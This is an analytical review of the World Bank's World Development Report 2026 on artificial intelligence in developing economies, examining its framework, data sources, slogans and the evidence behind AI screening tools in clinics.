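# The World Bank's World Development Report 2026: AI as a Lifeline for Developing Economies

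## What the report is and what its evidence consists of

The *World Development Report* is the annual flagship study of the World Bank, the international lender that finances projects and advises governments in poorer countries. Each edition has one theme, which in the *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is artificial intelligence. Its roughly 340 pages cover how firms and governments in developing countries use AI, what holds them back and what the governments should do. In a press release on 4 August 2026, the day the report came out, the World Bank (2026) summarized its message as being that AI might let these countries achieve within ten years what would otherwise take a hundred, if their governments move fast on electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

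Gaurav Nayyar of the World Bank directed the report, with a core team of thirteen. The economists Susan Athey of Stanford's business school and Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago served as academic leads. Akcigit's role ended on 30 June 2026, five weeks before publication. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, gave overall guidance and wrote the foreword. The team also took advice from a ten-member panel that included ministers from Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Nigeria and Google's head of public policy. It consulted OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Alibaba, among many others. Such companies have a commercial interest in the report's advice that every country should use existing AI tools, because they sell many of these tools or the chips behind them.

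On the copyright page, the Bank describes the report as a product of its staff, with outside contributions, and states that the findings do not necessarily reflect the views of the Bank, its Board of Executive Directors or the governments the directors represent. The report is therefore not a statement of lending policy or a position the member states have agreed to. The overview and the nine chapters have endnotes, unlike Gill's foreword and the press release, where the slogans appear.

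In its concept note, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* had the working title "Artificial Intelligence for Development". The note already had the three-part plan of explaining the technology, assessing its effects and setting policy priorities. Its policy part was organized around entrepreneurs, education and trust, while the published version is organized around the roles that governments play. The concept note was also more cautious in tone. After a single paragraph of hopeful examples, it has the sentence "Such optimism should not be unbridled." In the foreword to the published report, Gill urges developing economies to be optimistic, though he also lists the dangers.

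One of the report's main ideas comes from the 2016 edition, *Digital Dividends*. In it, the Bank argued that digital technology had spread quickly, but that many developing countries missed much of the benefit because they lacked "analog complements", meaning the infrastructure, skills and institutions that make the technology useful. Nayyar's team keeps that explanation and adds digital complements, such as data in local languages and access to computing power.

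### Who counts as a developing country

The Bank sorts 218 economies into four groups by gross national income per person, converted into dollars at smoothed exchange rates. It updates the list every 1 July, according to its *Who moves up and why?* (2026). For the twelve months to June 2026, the lower-middle-income band ran from $1,136 to $4,495 and the upper-middle-income band from $4,496 to $13,935, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Vietnam overtakes Philippines in national income per capita* (2025). Countries below the lower band are low-income, and those above the upper band are high-income. The upper-middle-income band now starts at $4,636, according to The Jordan Times' *Jordan reclassified as upper-middle-income economy by World Bank* (2026).

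Developing countries are all those below the high-income line. The group includes China and Brazil as well as Burundi and Mali, so an average over all of them can hide large differences. The charts also use income classifications from different years, so Jordan may appear in one group in one chart and in another a few pages later. It moved up a group in July 2026, largely because its statisticians had found that the economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they thought.

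The overview opens with a figure of 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, and Nayyar gives the same number in the United Nations' *World Bank / World Development Report* (2026), a short video shot a week before the launch. The catalogue entry for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) and the abstract in Polity's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) both give 5.6 billion. The catalogue entry does not explain the difference. Reclassification cannot be the cause, since the six countries that moved up in July 2026 (Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Togo and Viet Nam) all remain developing countries. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because the world has a little over eight billion people and 6.8 billion leaves a plausible remainder for the rich countries.

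### The frame of the argument

Nayyar's team builds on the concept of a general-purpose technology from economic history, meaning a technology that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The standard examples are steam power, electricity and the internet. The criteria go back to a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg.

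The World Bank team checked AI against these criteria in the concept note. It based breadth of use on Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that about 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It cited rising test results and falling prices as evidence of continuous improvement. The case is reasonable, but the evidence on breadth is American, and the team expected AI to spread faster in advanced economies. A general-purpose technology also doesn't necessarily benefit every country. The authors stress in the overview that countries which failed to invest in the foundations of earlier general-purpose technologies gained less from them and suffered most from the disruption.

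In the team's framework, what a developing country gets from AI depends on capabilities, concentration and complements. Capabilities are the thinking tasks that AI can now do or support and that poorer countries have too few trained people to do, such as reading medical scans or advising farmers. Concentration refers to the handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, that control the leading models, chips and data centres. The team sees a danger of dependence on foreign suppliers, but also a chance to build on models that others have paid for. Complements are everything AI needs around it, from electricity to literate users.

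From there the World Bank team derives three paths. Adopting means using existing AI tools as they are. Adapting means fitting them to local conditions, for instance by feeding a sowing app local data on soil, crops and seasons. Advancing means building frontier AI, which includes the most capable current models and the infrastructure behind them. The team argues that every country should adopt, but that most of the benefit lies in adapting, because a tool from elsewhere may give a nurse recommendations that clash with local medical practice. It reserves advancing for the few countries that can afford it, since the biggest American AI companies expected to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone.

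The distinction between adapting and advancing is less firm than the slogan suggests. The report's examples of countries that have begun to advance include InkubaLM, a model trained from scratch in five African languages. Its developers call it a small language model, and it is far from the frontier as the glossary defines it. In practice, "advance" seems to cover any model that a country trains from scratch, whatever its size. According to a note to the overview's policy table, the recommendations for adapting and advancing are also similar in kind and differ in how much money they require.

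World Development Report 2026 describes governments as enablers, users and regulators of AI. As enablers, they provide electricity, connectivity and schooling, and later data and computing power. As users, they buy AI for public services, which can create demand for locally made tools. The report recommends that, as regulators, they start with voluntary industry standards and existing laws before writing new laws.

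### Predictive, generative and small AI

Much of the report's evidence concerns predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes or assigns scores from data, such as crop yields or credit risk. It is older than generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code and includes the chatbots that public debate is mostly about. Gill's foreword recommends predictive AI for government back offices ahead of generative AI for public-facing services. A chatbot can also serve as the interface to a predictive system whose output a layperson could not otherwise interpret, and the concept note gives an example from the diagnosis of malaria and typhoid fever.

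The concept note also has a category for agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps on its own. The note said the report would concentrate on the other two kinds because the Bank had found little evidence on what agents do for development. But it also cited research in which the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every seven months, so that choice is likely to become outdated quickly.

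Small AI is the term that Gill leans on most, and it is slippery. The World Bank team explains it in a short essay between the chapters, "Small AI, Big Impact". One meaning is a model with few parameters, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. Size in this sense decides which machine can run it:

| Parameters | Memory needed | Where the model runs | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
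| Up to 10 billion | 2–20 gigabytes | Phone or laptop | None |
| 10–100 billion | 20–200 gigabytes | A single server | Local network, no internet |
| More than 100 billion | More than 200 gigabytes | Data centre | Constant internet |

The table's round numbers work out to roughly two gigabytes of memory per billion parameters. The boundaries matter because capable models have been shrinking fast. The smallest model about as good as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion by 2024. At the table's ratio, the memory needed fell from more than a thousand gigabytes, which requires a data centre, to under eight, which a good laptop has. Over the same two years, the price of a million tokens (word fragments) at that level of performance fell from about $20 to seven cents.

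"Small" can also describe a model built for one job, such as spotting a diseased leaf. Such a model needs only modest computing power and the right data, and a team can test it more easily than a model that answers any question. Sometimes it also performs better than a much larger model, as one small model trained to flag hate speech on Nigerian Twitter did.

The team also uses "small AI" in a third sense, for large models in data centres that people can call or text from a basic phone. Many people in developing countries own a mobile phone but no smartphone, and a basic handset cannot run even the models in the table's top row. Of the five applications the essay presents, Nuru, which diagnoses crop disease from photographs, and Cough Against TB, which screens for tuberculosis by sound, run offline on a phone. PROMPTS, which answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Swahili,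 runs on its own server. The mathematics tutor Rori and the voice service Ask Viamo Anything use large models in the cloud.

Gill says in the World Bank press release that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. His own team's examples support him if he means that these economies need not build or own them. If he means that the tools don't run on them, he is wrong about two of the five examples, including Rori, which he singles out for praise in the foreword. The advantages of small AI also depend on what a tool runs on. Only a small model saves much electricity or works without a signal. Avoiding usage fees and keeping data in the country require an open-weight model, one whose internal numerical values its maker has published, running on the user's own hardware. A service that sends users' text messages to a foreign cloud offers neither of these two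 advantages, though it may reach far more people.

The World Development Report 2026 acknowledges that smaller models have drawbacks. They can do less than larger ones, especially on open-ended tasks, and fail more often when conditions differ from those in their training data. Running one's own model costs more to set up but less per use than a commercial service, so it saves money only at high volume. The market may also never supply a tool, however cheap it is to run, if the people who need it cannot pay. The report gives African languages as an example of this problem and uses it to argue for public funding.

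### The data, and the AI that helped to sort them

The Bank gathered three data sets of its own for this edition. It surveyed formal firms in six developing countries, with the United States for comparison, about their use of AI. It asked government agencies around the world how they use AI and what stops them from using it more. It also collected about 6.1 million public procurement contracts and used language models to identify the ones for AI.

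Much of the remaining evidence comes from other people's research, including the trials in clinics and schools that Gill cites. Its quality varies, and the World Bank team acknowledges that it is thin in places. Thousands of applications exist and many pilots report benefits, but definitive evidence that AI speeds up growth, creates more and better jobs or improves public services at scale is, in the overview's words, "hard to find".

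*Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026), released a week after the launch, contains the code and much of the data behind the report's charts. An analytics team inside the Bank confirmed that the package reproduces the charts, but this check doesn't establish whether the underlying studies are sound. An outsider can rerun a good part of the package in about 40 minutes. It leaves out some raw data that the Bank isn't allowed to share, including the job advertisements used to estimate ChatGPT's effect on employment and the web traffic data used to measure how fast ChatGPT spread. In August 2026, the government survey and the procurement data were still listed as forthcoming.

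The team discloses that it used versions of Claude, DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and Gemini to help code and label unstructured data, and an in-house tool built on ChatGPT and Copilot to help clarify and shorten drafts. ChatGPT also generated the cover image. According to the disclosure, staff monitored this use closely and made every analytical judgment themselves. The team credits GPT-5 with classifying the procurement contracts in a note to the overview, but Nayyar and colleagues name DeepSeek and Gemini in the package. The choice of model could affect which contracts count as AI, and Nayyar and colleagues warn that a rerun may not give exactly the same classification.

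## The claim that AI could do in a decade what might take a century

The phrase about a decade and a century appears in several places in the Bank's launch material, and its meaning varies. In the report's foreword, Gill writes that AI could help bring medical, legal, educational and agricultural services to billions of people who lack them, "doing in a decade what might otherwise take a century". He is describing how many people can get a scan read or advice on when to plant, not forecasting incomes.

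The overview repeats the claim in two headings, both worded more strongly than the foreword. One, "Doing in a decade what once took a century", turns a guess about the future into a statement about the past. The other changes "could" to "can". The text under the first heading is about shortages of doctors, farm experts, business specialists and skilled officials, so the claim now also covers the growth of small businesses. In an abstract on Polity's website, the World Bank uses the phrase about adapting AI to defined problems, such as diagnosing disease and advising farmers.

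The World Bank's press release left the services out of the sentence, so anyone who read only that version could take it as a forecast about development in general. News outlets interpreted it differently. The Indian agency IANS put growth in its headline, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026), which was based on AFP's coverage, emphasized government.

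The claim would be absurd if it were about economic growth. At 4.1 percent a year, the baseline that Nayyar's team uses for developing countries, an economy becomes about 56 times larger in a century. Doing that in ten years would require growth of almost 50 percent a year, compared with 4.9 percent in the team's most optimistic AI scenario.

Gill's other slogan also has a narrower meaning in the foreword than in the headlines. "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it," he says in the World Bank press release. In the foreword, the lifeline is scarce knowledge that people could get by text message or phone call. He chose a rescue metaphor because he thinks the outlook is otherwise poor. He writes that development progress is at a 75-year low and that nothing else on the horizon offers as much upside. His hopes for growth are much more modest than a century of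 progress in a decade. In a separate outlook in June, according to Fortune (2026), he wrote that with good management the world economy could grow faster in the 2030s than in the 2000s.

### The shortage of experts

The argument for this claim starts with how long it takes to train people. Training a physician takes almost a decade, according to chapter 1, and a country that decides today to expand its professional workforce will wait a generation for the full result. The shortages are severe. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, compared with a world average of 16.7, while South Asia and the Middle East and North Africa had fewer than ten. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with about 15 in high-income countries.

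Earlier technologies did little about this. Computers took over routine office tasks and robots took over routine manual ones, because programmers could write down the rules. Nobody could write down the rules for the work of an agricultural extension officer, a government adviser who visits farms and may have to work out what is wrong with a crop from the farmer's description and a blurry photo of a leaf. Such officers rely on experience and often can't explain how they reached a judgment. AI models learn patterns from examples instead of following written rules, so they can now attempt this kind of task.

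Nayyar's team expects AI to relieve the shortage in three ways:

- **It lowers the entry requirements for a job.** If AI handles the most expert tasks, more people can do the rest. The team's example is a junior insurance officer who could run a branch because AI does the risk and compliance work.
- **It moves tasks to less specialized workers.** With an advisory tool, a junior extension officer could identify pests and interpret soil readings, which used to take a trained agronomist. The agronomist could then spend more time advising senior officials.
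- **It makes existing workers more productive.** A teacher who grades homework faster with AI has more time for the rest of the job.

As evidence for lower entry requirements, the World Bank team's overview cites studies of customer support, professional writing and software development, none of which is a service that Gill mentions. A chart in Chapter 1 of scarce occupations that AI might make easier to enter includes pharmacists, university teachers and hotel receptionists, but not physicians or schoolteachers. The trials in clinics and schools relate mainly to the other two mechanisms. The team describes all three mechanisms as theoretical and says that causal evidence on each is still evolving.

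Lower entry requirements may also hurt people already in a job, because their pay can fall when more people qualify for it. The authors expect pay to fall less in developing countries, or not at all, because demand there probably responds more strongly to lower prices.

AI can have opposite effects depending on whether anyone was already doing the work. Chapter 1 opens with two cases from about 2023. In Kenya, researchers gave maize farmers a chatbot that answered questions about planting, pests and soil, expertise they had previously got only from extension officers' occasional visits. At an outsourcing firm in India, AI took over account lookups and scripted answers that customer service staff were already handling.

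The World Development Report 2026 uses an idea that development economists call weak links to explain why poor countries should gain more than rich ones. A technology tends to bring the largest gains where the resource it supplements is scarcest. For example, a country with too little electricity benefits most from a new way of supplying it. But the idea also suggests a limit. If a clinic lacks medicines as well as a radiologist, a patient who is diagnosed faster still has to wait for the medicines. The overview gives a similar example of a drug company that uses AI to discover new medicines but lacks the capacity to test them on people.

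### The argument for haste

Gill and Nayyar both want countries to move quickly on AI. Nayyar called the window for getting it right "narrow", and Fitzgerald's launch-day story, *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (2026), focused on this warning. Gill cites the widening income gap between Britain and India as his reason. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the Industrial Revolution, he writes, and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century.

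New technologies have reached poorer countries progressively sooner. The World Bank puts the lag at about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. ChatGPT spread much faster. When it launched in November 2022, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months half came from middle-income countries.

This comparison mixes two measures. The lag for steam runs from first use in rich countries to wide use in poorer ones, whereas the ChatGPT figure is a share of traffic. Developing countries have more than 80 percent of the world's people, so even with half the traffic, they would use ChatGPT at most a quarter as much per person as rich countries. Chapter 1 has a fairer comparison. The internet took six years longer to reach 3 percent of the population in developing countries than in high-income ones, and ChatGPT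 took five months longer. That is a real change, though 3 percent is a low threshold and the average covers very different countries.

The overview also has figures by income group, from a 2026 study by Liu and Wang. They estimate the share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, almost two and a half years after its launch:

| Country group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
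|---|---|
| High-income | Nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

The figure in the top row is about 35 times the one in the bottom row. The gap would be wider among whole populations, because fewer people in low-income countries are online. On these figures, low-income countries as a group were still well short of the 3 percent mark. AI adoption then rose in all developing regions in the second half of 2025, according to Fortune, but the gap between rich and poor countries could still have widened. Nayyar's team points out that the data also don't show how much people use AI for work and how much for leisure.

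The distinction between arrival and use matters in the study that the team cites for the historical lags. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) looked at 25 major technologies of the past two centuries in 139 countries. If one plots telephone lines relative to GDP over time, for instance, the curves for different countries have much the same shape, but some start later, which gives the adoption lag, and some lie lower, which gives the intensity of use. The average lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies about half as intensively as Western ones.

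Over the two centuries, adoption lags in poor and rich countries converged, but the gap in intensity of use grew wider with newer technologies. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model, it reproduced about three-quarters of the increase in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000. Late adoption explained a significant part of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, and low use explained the divergence in the twentieth.

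The World Bank team sees AI's fast spread as a major opportunity for developing economies to catch up with living standards in richer countries, although it adds that gaps in use remain large. But its own source complicates the argument from speed, because it describes a century in which technologies arrived sooner and sooner while incomes in rich and poor countries drew further apart. The Bank's 20-year lag for the internet is also open to question. In a summary of this research, Comin (2016) writes that mobile phones and the internet reached developed and developing countries within "very few years" of each other. The two claims may be compatible if Comin means first arrival and the Bank means wide use. In that case, a government can infer little from early arrival about when most of its citizens will benefit.

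Chapter 2 gives a more concrete reason to hurry. The share of notable new AI models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020, so countries that want to adapt open models may find fewer good ones to choose from later.

### Whether a decade is enough

Neither the overview nor chapter 1 contains a calculation behind "a decade" or "a century". Neither gives a starting level, target or rate of progress for any of the services. As a rough illustration, Sub-Saharan Africa would need almost six times as many physicians per person to reach the 2019 world average. If the number per person grew by 1.8 percent a year, that would take about a century. Doing it in a decade would require growth of 19 percent a year.

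A century is therefore a plausible figure for training enough doctors at a slow pace. But AI doesn't add doctors, so the promise must be that people will get some of what doctors provide by other means. Gill doesn't say how much, which makes his claim hard to test. Ten years may be more than enough if a villager only has to be able to text a medical question to a chatbot. But if the villager must also get the test, the medicine and the operation, AI can do only part of the job.

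A deeper problem with the argument is that AI is supposed to get around the slow work of building skills and institutions, but it works best where those already exist. World Development Report 2026 acknowledges that infrastructure takes time to build, institutions adjust slowly and people acquire skills gradually. It also notes that factories got the full benefit of electricity only after rearranging their floors, and that businesses spent years changing their workflows before computers made them more productive.

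Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on this point in their essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on its capabilities. If they are right, better models won't bring benefits much sooner to a health ministry that can't yet buy, test and maintain them. Narayanan sat on the report's academic advisory committee, and Nayyar's team takes its description of AI as "an umbrella term" from earlier work by him and Kapoor.

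Gill's best answer is small AI, meaning cheap tools that work on basic phones and weak networks. In the foreword he recommends starting with these so that people can benefit before the slower investments are complete. This is persuasive for tools that advise a farmer or shopkeeper, who can act on the advice alone, but less so for tools used in a hospital or court, where many people have to change how they work together.

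AI could even slow the training of experts. Chapter 1 of World Development Report 2026 warns that schools may keep teaching skills that AI has made less useful, that people may value education less if they believe AI can do everything, and that students who rely on AI too much may become worse at thinking for themselves. A country that used AI in place of training might then have fewer people able to notice AI's mistakes.

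Moving fast is risky while evidence of benefits at scale is hard to find. Nayyar's team warns that governments may delay purchases until they know more, or buy systems that don't work or don't suit their needs. Gill would rather they act now, because he thinks countries lost too much by being passive in earlier technological revolutions. But according to the overview, the countries that gained most from those revolutions had both built the foundations and moved fast, so their example doesn't show that speed would help a country without the foundations.

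## Low-cost AI tools in clinics

The World Bank team considers medical imaging one of the few uses of AI in public services that are ready for wide adoption. The world has 44 radiologists per million people, less than half the number the team treats as adequate, and all low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists. Software that reads scans could let a nurse or technician do the first check and refer only some patients to a specialist.

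### From a photograph to a referral

Retinal damage from diabetes is a leading cause of preventable blindness among people of working age. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports on a trial, at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, of a tool that looks for this damage without a doctor's help. An operator photographs the patient's retinas and retakes any picture that the software rejects as too poor. This takes about ten minutes, and within another minute the software gives one of three results: disease present, see a specialist; no disease, test again in 12 months; or images not good enough. The operators learned the job from an online course and some remote coaching.

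A tool of this kind typically uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples, to turn the image into a score for how likely the disease is. Whoever sets up the tool chooses a threshold, and patients who score above it get a referral.

AI tools can analyze sound in much the same way. Cough Against TB, a phone app from the Indian institute Wadhwani AI, uses a recording of a cough and the symptoms the person reports. The software converts the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is at each moment, and a neural network uses it to estimate the likelihood of tuberculosis, according to The National's *How artificial intelligence is helping Kashmir fight tuberculosis* (2023). People whose estimated likelihood is above a threshold go for a test that can confirm the disease.

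### What the threshold decides

A screening tool's accuracy is measured by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* reports this trade-off for one X-ray model. At one setting, the model caught 90 percent of abnormal X-rays and cleared 71.9 percent of normal ones. Raising the threshold so that it cleared 90 percent of normal X-rays reduced the share of abnormal ones it caught to 69.1 percent.

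That model looks for any abnormality in the chest, but its figures can illustrate the choice that a tuberculosis program faces. Suppose health workers screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease:

| Threshold | Sick people flagged | Sick people missed | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (90% sensitivity, 71.9% specificity) | 90 | 10 | 2,782 |
| High (69.1% sensitivity, 90% specificity) | 69 | 31 | 990 |

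The low threshold finds 21 more cases but causes almost 1,800 more false alarms, or about 85 for each extra case. A district whose laboratory can handle only 1,100 tests could not use the low threshold. At either setting, most people flagged do not have tuberculosis. At the low threshold only 3 percent do, though the share would rise to 14 percent if 500 of the 10,000 people had the disease. The tool is therefore more useful in groups where tuberculosis is common.

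The World Health Organization's minimum for a community screening test is 90 percent sensitivity at 70 percent specificity, according to *Automatic Cough Classification for Tuberculosis Screening in a Real-World Environment* (2021). The World Bank team writes that Cough Against TB "correctly flagged 9 in 10 people", which presumably means 9 in 10 people with the disease. The team cites the developer's website for this figure and doesn't give the app's specificity. The figure means little without the specificity, because an app that flagged everyone would also detect every case.

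Wadhwani AI had screened more than 122,000 people with the app by July 2025 and flagged about 20,800 of them, or one in six. If 1 percent of those screened had tuberculosis, the app cleared about 83 percent of the healthy people, whatever its sensitivity. These totals can't show how many sick people it missed, which would require testing people the app did not flag. A health officer in the Indian state of Mizoram, quoted in Wadhwani AI's *Community health officers lead the charge for statewide AI based TB screening*, considers it an advantage that she doesn't need to test them. That saves time and tests, but it also means nobody notices the missed cases.

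Independent evidence on cough analysis is thin. For *AI-enabled tuberculosis screening in a high-burden setting using cough sound analysis* (2025), researchers searched the medical database PubMed in May 2025 and found only four peer-reviewed studies that checked such tools against a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Results differ widely:

- A classifier developed in Cape Town reached 93 percent sensitivity at 95 percent specificity in *Automatic Cough Classification for Tuberculosis Screening in a Real-World Environment*. The Stop TB Partnership's *AI-Powered Cough Analysis and Monitoring* lists this as an internal validation, meaning that the developers tested the tool on their own data.
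- In Nairobi, Sharma, Nduba and colleagues, in *TBscreen*, recorded 149 people with tuberculosis and 46 with other respiratory illnesses. Their model's sensitivity was 70 percent, and it worked better on patients with more bacteria. They warn that biased training data may have flattered earlier tools. Depending on the data set, their own model's sensitivity ranged from 16 to 80 percent, according to the Stop TB Partnership.
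- A developer of Swaasa, another Indian app, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that its sensitivity for tuberculosis was around 80 percent and its specificity about 65 percent. Both are below the WHO minimum.

Nine in ten is therefore possible for Cough Against TB, but it would be near the top of the range.

AI that reads chest X-rays has much better support. The WHO has recommended it for tuberculosis screening since 2021, and several products had passed the WHO's independent tests by 2025. The World Bank team describes two studies with opposite results on whether it saves money. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, a government assessment found that the software was more accurate and cheaper than radiologists. At lung health camps in Nigeria, where staff used portable X-ray machines, adding the software to a symptom check identified only eight more cases and raised costs significantly.

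In India, the software replaced a radiologist's reading of X-rays that the clinics already took. In Nigeria, it was added to a cheap questionnaire, and the machines and licences were major costs. The countries with the fewest radiologists probably have more in common with the Nigerian camps, since they have little specialist time to save. AI there must be justified by better health rather than lower spending, for instance by finding infectious people who have no symptoms yet.

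### What the eye-screening trial measured

In the foreword to the World Bank report, Gill writes that AI in Bangladesh increased the number of patients screened per day for diabetic eye problems by 40 percent. Chapter 5 repeats the claim but gives the figure as 39.5 percent. The figure comes from the Rangpur trial, but it does not measure the number of people screened.

Abramoff and colleagues randomly assigned 105 clinic days between March and July 2022 to a control group (54 days) or an intervention group (51 days). On all of these days, patients with diabetes who qualified and agreed to take part had the AI examination. There were 499 patients on control days and 494 on intervention days, or between nine and ten a day in both groups. On control days, all of them then saw one of three retina specialists whatever the result. On intervention days, the 331 patients whom the software cleared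 could go home.

The researchers measured how many visits the clinic completed per hour of a specialist's time:

| Patients counted | Control days | Intervention days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | 1.14 | 1.59 | 39.5% |
| All patients | 3.36 | 4.05 | 21% |

Specialists saw about 17 patients with diabetes a day in both groups. The extra visits were those that ended without the patient seeing a specialist, and other patients with diabetes filled the freed specialist appointments. The 21 percent in the bottom row is the more useful figure for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool.

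This is still good evidence by the field's standards. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and neither the specialists nor the patients knew whether it was an intervention day or a control day. The tool flagged 94 percent of the patients in whom a human grader saw disease and cleared 84 percent of the others. But the specialists scheduled no more treatments on intervention days than on control days (0.61 a day against 0.70), and the trial did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight. The hospital also had far more patients than it could see, so open places filled at once, which would not happen in a quiet clinic. The research team included staff of Digital Diagnostics, which makes the tool.

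The trial shows that AI can save a specialist's time in a hospital that already has specialists, but it is weaker evidence for places that have none. A trial in Rwanda, which the World Bank team also cites, comes closer to that situation. Patients who got an AI result were 30.1 percent more likely to follow up on a referral than those who waited for a person to grade their images. Speed probably matters here because a patient who has gone home is hard to bring back. Abramoff and colleagues write that only about 30 percent of patients complete their care when images are graded remotely.

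The World Development Report 2026 warns that wider screening could simply move the queue to hospitals that are already short of staff.

### Why tools fail when they move

The eye-screening tool performed about as well in Bangladesh as in an earlier American trial. In that trial of 900 patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. The two trials used different reference standards, so the small differences from the Rangpur results mean little.

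The World Bank team cites a 2020 study by Beede and colleagues in which another eye-screening tool rejected more than 20 percent of nurses' images because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images. In Rangpur, by contrast, only 34 of 993 examinations ended without usable images. Staff there had given every patient drops to widen the pupils, which lets in more light, and they could try three times. A rejected image means the patient must see a specialist anyway or come back another day, so a tool that is accurate on good images may save very little work if it rejects many others.

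The most detailed study of such a failure is *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (2024). Yang, Nguyen and colleagues trained models in Oxford to predict from vital signs and blood tests whether a patient has COVID-19, using 701 confirmed cases and about 115,000 hospital visits from before the pandemic. They then tested the models on 72,223 patients at four British hospital groups and 3,431 patients at two hospitals in Viet Nam.

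Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In Britain the Oxford models scored between 0.76 and 0.82. In Viet Nam, the best type of model did as follows:

| Model | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, unchanged | 0.58 | 0.52 |
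| Trained only on the hospital's own patients | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Oxford model, retrained with data from Ho Chi Minh City | 0.71 | 0.65 |

In Ho Chi Minh City, the unchanged model flagged 91 percent of the infected patients but also 86 percent of the uninfected ones. Moving the threshold can't fix this because the model barely distinguishes the two groups. Retraining improved the results, which supports the World Bank's advice to adapt tools to local conditions, but they remained below the British results.

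The World Bank team attributes the drop to differences in patient demographics, but Yang and colleagues mention ethnicity only as a possible factor, which they didn't have the data to test, and give at least as much weight to the type of hospital. The British patients had come to emergency departments for any reason, while the Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at hospitals for infectious diseases, where 65 to 75 percent had COVID-19 and most of the others had another infection. COVID-19 is much harder to distinguish from bacterial pneumonia than from an injury such as a broken leg. Some records also seemed to contain errors, such as a haemoglobin value that was probably ten times too low because of a mix-up in units.

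On this reading, the model might have failed just as badly in a British intensive care unit. A health ministry should therefore ask whether a tool has worked on the same kind of patient, not only in a country with a similar income.

AI tools can also carry over medical habits from the countries that supplied their training data. One of the World Bank's main examples is a tool in Nigeria, studied by McPeak and colleagues in 2024, that recommended far too many laboratory tests. It had learned from data in high-income countries, and the World Bank team writes that its norms suited Los Angeles better than Lagos. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) reports a similar problem in Uganda, where neurologists checked a language model's prescriptions for epilepsy. The model often agreed with the local doctors, but its errors followed Western prescribing habits.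 A usable tool would have to account for which drugs a clinic can get, what they cost and how often patients can return.

The researchers' remedy is to revise the model's written instructions in several rounds, based on its past errors, without changing the model itself. They then combine the answers from the different versions of the instructions. When those answers disagree, the tool can refer the patient to a specialist.

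Fitting a tool to local practice has a drawback that isn't apparent in the Nigerian example. If clinics order few tests because patients can't pay for them, rather than because patients don't need them, the tool will copy that shortcoming.

### Language models that advise staff and patients

In poor countries, language models have an advantage over the screening tools because they can answer many kinds of medical questions without being trained on large numbers of local patient records. By 2024 they could diagnose written practice cases about as well as general physicians. Charities and technology companies are now investing heavily in them. But the World Bank team subtitles its discussion of language models in frontline health care "Not yet a priority", because results with real patients are mixed.

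Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, has worked on this problem for years. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda began with fixed decision trees that displayed reminders for a few common conditions, but could not cover the variety of cases its clinicians face. Penda then introduced a language model that commented on a visit at the clinician's request, and checked 100 random cases for safety before developing the tool further.

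The World Bank team cites this work together with a cluster-randomized trial that Agweyu and colleagues published in June 2026. The team reports that a language model that alerted Kenyan clinicians to possible problems led to better patient records and closer adherence to guidelines, for example on drug doses. It did not significantly improve patients' health, and Gill promises more than better records. A health benefit would be hard to detect, though, because many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover anyway.

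In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues (2026) evaluated a language model using on-site physicians and laboratory tests. According to the World Bank team, the model did not reliably spot diagnoses that health workers had missed. The workers found its advice helpful but were poor at telling good advice from bad. This seriously weakens the case for using AI to let less qualified staff do more advanced work, because someone has to notice when the AI is wrong.

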